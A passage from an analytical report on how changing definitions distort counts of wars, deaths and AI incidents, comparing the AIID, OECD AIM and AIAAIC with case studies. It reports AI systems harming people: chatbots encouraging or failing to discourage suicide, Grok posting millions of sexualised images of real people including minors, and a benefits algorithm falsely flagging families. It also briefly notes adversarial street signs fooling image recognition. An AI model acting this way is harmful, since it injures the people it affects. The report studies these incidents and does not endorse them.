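Changing the data set reverses the trend in how often wars begin. In Correlates of War, wars began about half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, while in Project Mars they began nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century. Project Mars records about 1.34 new wars a year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but 49 did, and the probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000.

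The evidence is weaker for bigger wars. The median war over the whole period had 4,178 battle deaths. At the old rate, about 40 wars would have exceeded that size, but only 28 did. The probability of so few at the old rate is roughly 3 percent. Well above that size, Spagat and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of no change in absolute numbers. They calculate that even at the median, their test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in the rate. Conventional wars have therefore probably become less frequent, but very large wars are too rare to show whether the danger of another has fallen.

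### Repairing a break in a series

When compilers announce a new rule and its date, analysts can often correct the series for the change. These steps use the example in which a lower threshold raised the count from four events a year to seven.

1. **Apply one rule to every year.** The analyst drops the killings with exactly three deaths from the later years and has a series with a threshold of four throughout. If the records allow this, it is the best repair.
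2. **Double code an overlap period.** If reclassifying every year would take too much work, coders classify the same events under both the old rule and the new one for a sample of years.
3. **Compute the comparability ratio.** This is the count under the new rule divided by the count under the old rule for the same events, here 7/4 = 1.75. Multiplying the older counts by 1.75 estimates what the new rule would have produced.
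4. **Publish both series.** Readers can then see how much of a jump comes from the rule, and analysts can check whether the ratio stays constant.
5. **Model a step at the date of the change.** A statistical model of the whole series can include a sudden jump on that date as well as a gradual trend.

The ratio needs a margin of error, because an overlap period with few events gives a poor estimate. When the new rule only adds events, the ratio is 1 + *b*/*a*, where *a* is the number of events that pass both rules and *b* is the number that pass only the new one. The standard error of the logarithm of *b*/*a* is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

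| Overlap period | Old rule | New rule | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.17 to 4.35 |
| 10 years | 40 | 70 | 1.75 | 1.47 to 2.20 |
| 20 years | 80 | 140 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 2.05 |

Mother Jones's change of threshold lengthened its list for 2013 to 2020 from 38 shootings to 57. The same method gives a ratio of 1.50 for this change, with an interval from 1.29 to 1.87.

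Suppose the list had four events a year before the change and has 10.5 a year after it. The adjusted earlier rate is 4 × 1.75 = 7, so the real rise is 50 percent, although the published count grew by 163 percent. If the ratio comes from a ten-year overlap, its interval is consistent with a real rise of 19 to 79 percent, and chance variation in the counts themselves would widen that range.

A common form of the step model is

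log(expected count) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × step

where the step is 0 before the change of rule and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *b* measures the trend and *c* the jump. An analyst who estimates *c* from the yearly counts alone will attribute to the rule anything else that changed on the same date. Mother Jones's lower threshold applies from January 2013, the month after the Newtown shooting. If attacks became more or less frequent after Newtown, the model would mistake that for part of the effect of the threshold. Double coding avoids this, because the analyst can set *c* to the logarithm of the comparability ratio, about 0.56 for a ratio of 1.75, instead of estimating it.

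### Causes of death in 1999

Health statisticians have used this method for decades because the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of causes of death, changes periodically. In 1999 the United States moved from the ninth revision, with about 5,000 categories, to the tenth, with about 8,000. The tenth revision also changed the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

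Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect of the change in classification by taking deaths from 1996 that had already been coded under ICD-9 and coding them again under ICD-10. Their sample covered 1,852,671 deaths, 80 percent of that year's total. It was not random, because most of the missing deaths were ones whose certificates the coding software had rejected, and they left out comparability ratios for causes that the sample represented poorly. *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the final figures.

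| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |
| Motor vehicle injuries | 0.8527 | 0.9527 |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 0.9852 |
| Homicide | close to 1 | 1.0020 |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | 1.0093 |
| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | 1.2555 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by 30.7 percent, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, mostly because the rules for coding causes of death changed. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and the new rules more often required coders to choose that illness as the underlying cause. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982, the ratio of deaths assigned to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules to those assigned under the old ones, gives 64,144. Under a constant rule, the fall was therefore 0.7 percent.

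Many deaths can change category even when the ratio is near 1. The count for heart disease fell by about 1.5 percent, which was a net loss of 8,841 deaths in the sample. Cancer gained many deaths that coders had previously attributed to pneumonia, but it lost about as many others.

The tenth revision's rule for motor vehicle injuries required explicit mention of a "motor" vehicle. US officials then decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough, which raised the preliminary comparability ratio from 0.8527 to 0.9754. A comparability ratio can therefore change when coders apply a rule differently, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

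Small numbers make ratios unreliable here too. Arizona Department of Health Services' *Cause-of-death categories and comparability ratios for selected 113 causes of death* gives 37 salmonella deaths under the old revision and 30 under the new one. The ratio is 0.81, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.94.

Analysts can also misjudge the margin of error. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* adjusts the number of septicemia deaths in 1998 to 379, with a range from 375.3 to 382.7, and concludes that the 376 deaths in 1999 were not a substantial change. The conclusion is sound, but the range reflects only the uncertainty in the comparability ratio. Chance alone could move a count of 379 by about 38 in either direction, so 400 deaths in 1999 would have been outside the range without being evidence of a real rise.

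### The FBI's redefinition of rape

The FBI's rape statistics have a similar break in 2013, when the agency replaced a definition that was more than 80 years old. The old definition covered only the forcible rape of women. The new one covers victims of either sex and more kinds of sexual penetration, and it requires a lack of consent rather than force.

Some police agencies already used a detailed reporting system that recorded these offences separately, so the FBI could apply both definitions to the same data. The FBI's *Rape addendum* gives 26,994 offences in 2013 under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, 1.42 times as many. Of the 11,256 additional offences, 7,602 were classified as sodomy, 3,043 were assaults with an object, and 611 were rapes of men.

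Only 6,328 of 18,415 agencies used the detailed system, and they were not a representative sample. The FBI therefore presented the 41.7 percent increase as a general guide and expected the figure to differ between states.

The FBI published national estimates under both definitions but used only the old one in trend tables. Some agencies could not yet report under the new definition. Where agencies in one state used different definitions, the FBI scaled the minority's figures up or down to fit the majority's definition. Some other tables combined figures from both definitions because the FBI's computer system could not separate them.

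Early figures show why both series were necessary. According to Chokshi (2014), police recorded 14,400 rapes in the first half of 2013, up 9 percent from 13,242 a year earlier, but under the old definition the number fell by 10.6 percent. Each agency reported under one definition or the other, so the two figures may cover different places. That makes the fall weaker evidence than a comparison of the same agencies would be.

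### When repair fails

Some old records lack the information needed to apply a new definition. Agencies outside the detailed system sent the FBI totals for rape under the old definition, and those totals don't show how many men were victims. Multiplying such a total by 1.42 gives an estimate under the new definition, but this assumes that the mix of offences was the same in earlier decades and in those agencies.

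In other cases the compilers never collected the events. Analysts can apply a stricter rule to a broad list, but they need a new search to expand a narrow one, such as Mother Jones's list for the years before 2013. Likewise, adjusting the count of 95 wars in Correlates of War would not have recovered the colonial wars it left out. A new search also reintroduces recency bias, which a comparability ratio does not correct.

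The ratio can change over time. Under the ninth revision of the ICD, coders classified terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while under the tenth they count any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease. Adding the old counts for presenile dementia and Alzheimer's disease therefore gives a good estimate of the new count for Alzheimer's disease.

| Year | Alzheimer's disease, old rule | Presenile dementia, old rule | Sum | Approximate ratio |
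|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 33,274 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 36,097 | 1.61 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 38,397 | 1.69 |

Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999, because doctors were writing the looser terms on more certificates. If an analyst applied the 1996 ratio to the 1998 deaths, the adjusted figure would be about 35,300 instead of 38,400. Deaths would then appear to rise by about 9 percent with the switch to the new revision, for reasons unrelated to the disease.

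The ratio for a victim threshold can also change over time. In the earlier example of shootings with six victims each, lowering the threshold from four deaths to three gives a ratio of 1.9 when half of the victims die and 2.5 when 40 percent die. An analyst who measured the ratio in one decade and applied it to another with different medical care would correct by too much or too little, even if both thresholds had stayed the same.

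When a definition drifts without a written amendment, researchers can reclassify the whole archive under current criteria, as the OECD has done with older AI records. A less laborious method is to have one group of coders classify a sample of events from every year, in random order and without dates, and compare their decisions with the original ones. Both methods fail where the evidence behind the old decisions is gone, as it is where links in the Gun Violence Archive have expired.

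## What AI incident databases record, and how their rules have changed

Compilers of AI incident databases decide whether an event did harm and whether an AI system helped to cause it, without requiring a minimum number of victims. Both decisions take more judgement than counting deaths. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has revised its written criteria several times since 2020. The OECD has kept the same definitions since 2024 but has replaced the software that applies them in its incident monitor, AIM.

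### The AIID from 2020 to 2025

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 with a very broad scope. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described a collection of cases in which intelligent systems had caused "safety, fairness, or other real world problems". The paper sets no minimum amount of harm and does not define an intelligent system. Early examples on the database's website ranged from a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that set off a "flash crash" in a financial market.

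One of the first entries, incident 3, covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner, in which an automatic flight-control program pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Whether such a program counts as AI is debatable. McGregor noted that people also disagreed about how much of the blame lay with the technology rather than with human factors.

The first collectors were stricter than this scope suggests. According to the AI Incident Database's history page, they searched Google for key words from existing lists of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. They left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that described no real harm. The same searches would return different results today, so it is hard to check the early years for missing cases.

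The AI Incident Database's editors expected their criteria to change. *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that no clear line separates algorithms, intelligence and the harms they cause, so the editors accept or reject reports under "adaptive criteria", a growing set of rules in their guide for editors.

Within two years, the review queue had filled with reports that did not qualify. In response, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, split the database into two tiers. They defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They modeled the split on computer security, where specialists list a known weakness in a program separately from an actual exposure of someone's data.

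In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues gave examples from the backlog. One report described an AI "prosecutor" developed in China, which had not yet harmed anyone. Another was a warning about deepfakes in online relationships but gave no specific case. A third covered research showing that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software.

Whether some reports count as an incident depends on what editors treat as harm. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints, but editors were holding them back until someone reported a specific misidentification. McGregor and colleagues pointed out that editors could instead have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment, which would have made it an incident immediately.

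According to the blog post, the choice between "issue" and "incident" usually depends on whether someone alleges that an event meets the stricter criteria. If a journalist finds one person whom a system wrongly identified, an issue can become an incident even though the system has not changed.

The second tier may also have lowered the incident count by giving editors another place for doubtful reports. Before 2022, they had to either admit such a report as an incident or leave it in the queue. Coding a sample of earlier reports under both the old and new rules would show how large this effect was.

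McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, an incident that shares its system and causes with one already in the database and has similar harms. They wanted to save editors' time, because a single chatbot or image generator can produce thousands of similar failures. If a checkpoint system misidentified 40 people, editors could enter one incident with 39 variants instead of entering 40 incidents or leaving some out.

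By 2024 the definition of an incident had changed again to specify harm "to people, property, or the environment", according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The definition of an issue had expanded to include near harms that had not yet happened. Harm itself remained loosely defined. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the AIID asked contributors to record a harm if they could make a "plausible argument" that one had occurred.

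### Version 2 of the editors' guide

On October 1, 2026, the AIID adopted a much longer set of rules, written by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Editors now ask five questions about a possible incident:

1. **Is there a specific event?** A traceable series of events also qualifies, but a general risk or trend does not.
2. **Can the editor identify an AI system?** The exact model may be unknown, as long as a source shows that AI was involved.
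3. **Did the system help to cause the harm?** It is not enough that an AI company employed someone or that the data were meant for training AI.
4. **Was there harm, or a credible near harm?** Merely annoying a user is not enough.
5. **Is the evidence adequate?** Editors need one or more sources for the main facts.

A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power to stop it, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A scam with a cloned voice can qualify if a bank employee stops the victim from sending money.

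Suppose a factory robot moves dangerously 20 times a year, and a worker stops it each time. If the maker adds an automatic shutdown that works every time, the number of possible incidents under this rule falls from 20 to zero, although the robot's arm still malfunctions just as often. The workers are safer, but a researcher using the count to study how reliably the robot moves would miss the continuing fault.

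Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out forecasts, general criticism of a product, and stories in which AI is only a funding goal or a company's line of business. They also exclude errors that stay within testing or a private draft. For example, a legal citation invented by a chatbot becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court, but not if the lawyer catches it first. Routine service failures do not count, even if thousands of users complain, unless they have a serious effect such as interrupting emergency care. Editors can override these exclusions when a source documents an event that meets the tests for cause and harm.

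Version 2 requires a "documented adverse consequence", which appears stricter than the earlier "plausible argument", so some events that editors admitted in 2024 might be rejected today. Atherton and McGregor say that the guide incorporates practices editors had already developed, so part of the change may be spread over the years before October 1, 2026. An analyst who modelled it as a single step at that date could misdate part of it. By default, the new rules apply only to new records and those that editors are actively revising, so the archive mixes decisions made under different standards.

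Counts for a particular company or system can also change without any new incidents. Editors tag the people, organisations and technologies involved in each incident, and they sometimes merge two tags for the same company. If 30 incidents were tagged with a company's short name and 12 others with its full legal name, merging the tags would raise the company's count from 30 to 42. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to note the date of any copy of the data they use.

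Later cleanup can have a similar effect. Editors replace uninformative tags such as "Unknown" and move product names out of the fields meant for companies. They do not have to research which systems were involved every time they edit an old record for another reason, so newer records will tend to have fuller tags. A chart of incidents involving chatbots could rise partly because of this difference in tagging.

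Editors can also change the overall total when they clean up existing records. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

### How AIM selects incidents from the news

AIM began its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. Under definitions the OECD published in May 2024, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The OECD therefore classifies a near miss as a hazard, while the AIID counts it as an incident.

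The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software has applied these definitions since November 2024:

1. **Collecting the news.** A company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. **Classifying clusters.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and removes those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
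3. **Classifying articles.** The models then classify each article from its text. If the articles disagree with the cluster's label, the cluster takes the most common label among them. A cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are about hazards.
4. **Adding details.** A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their countries.
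5. **Merging.** The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries. A language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them, and if none matches, AIM creates a new entry.

Because so few clusters qualify, small classification errors can greatly distort the count. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 clusters describe real incidents or hazards, and the models find all 10 but wrongly accept 1 percent of the other 990. AIM would add about 20 entries that day, half of them false. If a new model wrongly accepted 2 percent, AIM would add about 30. Mass killings are also rare in the FBI's homicide file, so small errors there can distort their count too. Checking the articles separately should catch some of AIM's errors, but the OECD does not give an error rate.

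The OECD's methodology also gives two daily averages for the incidents and hazards AIM records, about 10 in one place and 30 in another, which would be roughly 3,650 or 11,000 entries a year. The figures may come from different dates, or from before and after merging, but the OECD does not explain the difference.

Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning methods to classify events. The OECD is reclassifying the earlier incidents and hazards with the new method to make the series consistent. It gives no comparability ratio or other measure of how much the November 2024 change raised or lowered the count.

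The OECD could calculate the missing ratio from its reclassification if it kept the old labels beside the new ones. But it says the work covers incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. Unless the OECD also rechecks the news that the old software rejected, it can remove false entries from the earlier years but cannot add events that the software missed. Mother Jones's list has the same limitation for pre-2013 attacks with three deaths.

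AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a story that returns to the news after a trial or an official report can enter the database again.

AIM's categories have apparently changed without an update to the methodology. In March 2026, its software classified some articles as "complementary information", meaning background or follow-up coverage. That label is not one of the three categories the OECD describes.

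### AIAAIC and controversies

AIAAIC's scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes algorithms and controversies. A benefits agency's fixed formula could qualify as an algorithm even if no one would call it AI. A public dispute over a camera system could qualify as a controversy before anyone shows that the cameras have harmed someone. AIID editors would treat such a dispute as an issue or leave it out.

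A database that includes controversies records early objections that a strict test of harm would exclude, but its count also depends more on public attention. If journalists and campaigners examine twice as many AI systems, they will probably start more controversies, even if the systems are no more harmful than before.

AIAAIC and the AIID are not fully independent sources. AIAAIC grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, and McGregor thanked Pownall for helping to collect the AIID's first incidents. If an early case appears in both databases, both entries may come from the same list.

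A change in AIAAIC's practice is also harder to date from its records. *Why We Need to Know More* shows that AIAAIC gave only a year for each case, while the AIID had fields for beginning and ending dates.

### One vulnerability under three rules

The altered street signs from the AIID's backlog show how the three rules differ. The table applies each rule to the same weakness at stages from the laboratory to an injury. AIAAIC leaves more to its editors' discretion, so its column gives only the likely result.

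| Event | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that an altered stop sign fools a car's software | Issue | Hazard | Controversy, if people object publicly |
| A prankster alters a real sign, and the car's backup system brakes in time | Usually an issue | Hazard | Incident or controversy |
| The car drives past the sign, and another driver swerves to avoid it | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | Incident |
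| The car drives past the sign and hits a cyclist | Incident | Incident | Incident |

For the same four events, the AIID would list two incidents and AIM one, but AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards would be four. AIM would also not include any event that the news did not cover, so the laboratory result might never appear there if it was published only in a technical journal.

The AIID has changed how it treats laboratory results. Its first collectors left out academic cases, and by 2022 such reports were waiting in the queue. Since the database separated issues from incidents, editors have been able to enter them as issues.

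Computer attacks are harder to classify than altered signs because attackers constantly probe systems for weaknesses. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat every blocked attempt as a near harm. A failed attack can qualify if it put a real target in danger and something independent of the system's own safeguards prevented the damage.

### The but-for test

AIID editors use the but-for test from law to decide whether AI helped cause a harm. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. If so, the event does not qualify. The system does not have to be the only cause or even the main one.

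An early form of the test appeared in the 2022 discussion of checkpoints. McGregor and colleagues noted that people might argue that human guards would still harm Palestinians without the facial recognition. If so, the event might fail the requirement that it would not have happened without AI.

The but-for question alone does not specify what the editor should imagine in place of the system, and the answer can depend on that choice. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Without the taxi, there would have been no collision, but with a human driving it, the same collision might have happened. Version 2 ordinarily treats such a collision as an incident.

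The OECD does not require this comparison. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system "indirectly" leads to harm, and a language model can find an indirect link in many news stories. AIM's rule on causation is therefore looser than the AIID's, although its definition of an incident is stricter about near misses.

Two events in February 2026 killed enough people to pass any of the victim thresholds for mass killings, but AI's role in both is uncertain. Compilers of mass-killing data rarely face this problem, because they don't have to work out whether the deaths would have happened without the killer's weapon.

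### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, recorded the strike as a single event that killed at least 157 people, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

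US forces were using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude. A Guardian article, summarised in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, traces the mistake to a US military intelligence database that still listed the school as a military building. NRI Affairs reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did "not know exactly" how Claude had been used.

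The result of the but-for test depends on what AI-assisted targeting is compared with. Human planners working from the same outdated database might have chosen the same building, in which case AI made no difference. But the software helped US and Israeli forces attack more than a thousand targets quickly. At a slower pace, someone might have had time to notice that the building was a school. To decide between these accounts, an editor would need to know how the target was chosen and who checked it.

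The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts documented allegations without ruling on them, so its editors could include the strike before the dispute was settled. *Incident 1492* records it as one incident with at least 150 deaths. The title calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated, and one of the two attached reports is the Guardian article that disputes the blame placed on AI. But an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause, and a researcher who downloaded only that field would miss the editors' qualifications.

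AIM has at least four entries that appear to cover the strike. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from March 13, gives more than 175 deaths and labels the event an incident. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from March 18, gives 165 to 180 deaths and labels it a hazard. The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), from May, covers both more than 160 deaths in Iran and a contract for software to detect naval mines. AIM's software classified this entry as a hazard too, on the grounds that the contract had not yet harmed anyone. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, gives about 120 children killed and labels the event an incident, despite "uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude.

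Adding up the deaths in these entries gives at least 620, about four times Airwars's minimum. Two more entries from early March overlap with them because they cover the wider air campaign. The OECD's *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026) refers to about 900 strikes, and the OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026) refers to more than a thousand targets.

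AIM's method explains how an entry with at least 165 deaths could be labelled a hazard. The March 18 entry has six articles, most about Anthropic's dispute with the US military or company policy. The software classified three as hazards, two as complementary information and one, which discussed the fatal targeting error, as an incident, so "hazard" was the most common label. The summary comes from a separate step that uses only three articles, so it could describe deaths that did not affect the label. The explanation for the whole entry is identical to the one for an article about Anthropic's court case, including the finding that no direct harm had occurred.

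### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died. According to a Le Monde report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, the attacker killed two relatives before killing five children and a teacher at the local secondary school. American lists would leave out the shooting because it happened in Canada, but their rules would otherwise be easy to apply. The shooting has eight victims under a 24-hour rule and six under a rule that counts only the school, so it meets a threshold of four either way.

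The attacker had used ChatGPT to describe scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the chats and staff reviewed them. OpenAI confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it had closed the account in June 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that staff had debated alerting the police, but the company did not do so at the time because it saw no credible and imminent threat.

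One argument for including the shooting is that the chatbot itself contributed. Victims' families claim that the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played a part, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The event could pass the but-for test if the chats encouraged the attacker or helped with the planning, but not if the attacker would have done the same without them. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

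The AIID's editors included the case for a different reason: the "AI-mediated flagging and escalation process", meaning the way OpenAI detected the chats and decided what to do about them. This reason doesn't fit the but-for test well. Without the flagging system, OpenAI would probably have known less about the user, and the shooting could still have happened in the same way.

The case qualifies only if the editor compares what happened with a better process, in which OpenAI warned the police and the police stopped the attack. Version 2 gives some support for this comparison, because under its rules a system's omission can count as a cause, and human operators and company procedures can be part of an AI system. But the editor is then asking whether a better process would have prevented the harm, instead of whether the harm would have happened without AI. If editors applied that reasoning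 widely, the count could rise as companies monitored more conversations, because each new warning system creates new chances to miss or mishandle a threat.

The AIID lists the shooting as one incident, with 45 reports attached. Some cover lawsuits and OpenAI's apology, which editors treat as later developments in the same case.

The OECD's AIM has at least three entries on the Canadian school shooting, all classified as incidents. *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026) is dated February 21, and *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI Safety* (2026) is dated February 25. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) followed in September, after plaintiffs had filed 37 lawsuits in California. Nobody else had died, but the new coverage came long after the four-day limit, and AIM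 did not merge it with the earlier entries.

The three entries also differ in how they describe the AI system and its role. The first is tagged as anomaly detection and the other two as chatbots, so a researcher who sorted AIM's data by task would find the shooting in both groups. In February the software described ChatGPT as having "indirectly led" to the harm. In September it reported a "direct link", citing claims in the lawsuits that the plaintiffs had yet to prove.

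## Why AI incidents lack a settled victim, place or date

Researchers can regroup killings under a different rule for what counts as one event if they know who the victims were and where and when they were killed. AI incidents often lack at least one of these facts. The number of victims may be unknown, or the developer, user and victim may be in different countries, and some harms build up over years without a clear start.

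### Records that cover many harms

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to pick out the matching records and estimate how many such conversations each one covered. The model found two records for 2024, each about one person's suicide. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

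Six of the 2025 records are about individuals, and three are about safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composites, which each cover many separate harms in a single database entry. Two of the composites account for almost all of the increase. One concerns an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

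Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor, AIM, which has more duplicates and composites. They then removed both by hand.

| What the count covers | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, records about individuals | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
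| AIM, separate individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The individual cases are the easiest to interpret, but there are very few. A rise from two to six gives a z of about 1.5 by the square-root test used earlier for mass killings, so chance could explain the rise.

Even the largest estimate is not a count of victims. OpenAI's statement was about users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the chatbot may have responded well to many of them. Anyone who converts the statement into a number of harmful conversations has to assume a failure rate, which may be one reason the top of the range is 11 times the bottom.

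The AIID's October 2026 rules could change these figures again. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify a study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern but identifies no particular cases. If editors reclassified the two large composites under this rule, nearly all of the estimated harm for 2025 would no longer be counted under incidents.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

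Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families who received childcare benefits of fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Dutch families* page shows one record of the scandal, with six reports attached.

The best count of victims comes from the compensation scheme. According to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as harmed. If the AIID had given each recognised parent a separate record, these would have far outnumbered the rest of the database, which had just over 750 incidents in 2024.

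The number of recognised victims depended heavily on how officials assessed applications. They first did a quick test, then a full assessment that drew on more information and the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, had not passed the quick test. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch parliament, puts the figure at 14,805 by March 2026 and adds 92 parents whom officials recognised only after a formal objection. Officials had yet to settle about 2,200 such objections at the end of 2025.

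The scheme's total also does not isolate the harm done by AI, which is what AIID editors ask about. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists many causes of the scandal besides the algorithm, including harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless recovery of benefits. Some parents would have been falsely accused without any AI, and the compensation figures do not separate them from those the algorithm flagged, so the total overstates the number of parents harmed by AI. It also understates the number of people harmed by the scandal, because it leaves out children and former partners, who have their own schemes.

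### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

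The newspaper and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a share but no total.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
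| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | not given |

These samples are large enough that chance explains little of the gap. With 20,000 random images, a share of 65 percent has a margin of error below one percentage point. Different definitions probably explain much more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, including men. In the AI Forensics sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire presented as women. They appeared in about 43 percent of all images, close to the newspaper's 41 percent.

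Estimates for children differ even more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5 percent, and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics reported that 2 percent of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share is four times as high, but it includes people who looked 18 and is not limited to sexualised images.

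These figures count images and don't show how many people were in them. Conger and colleagues mention an older forum, Mr. Deepfakes, that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. At the same ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women. Nobody knows whether that ratio applies to Grok, and the true number could be much smaller if a few people were targeted heavily.

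The estimates also do not measure consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified images by what they showed, so its total could include images of invented people or of users who asked for pictures of themselves. Yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an automatically written AIM entry, describes about 3 million images as non-consensual.

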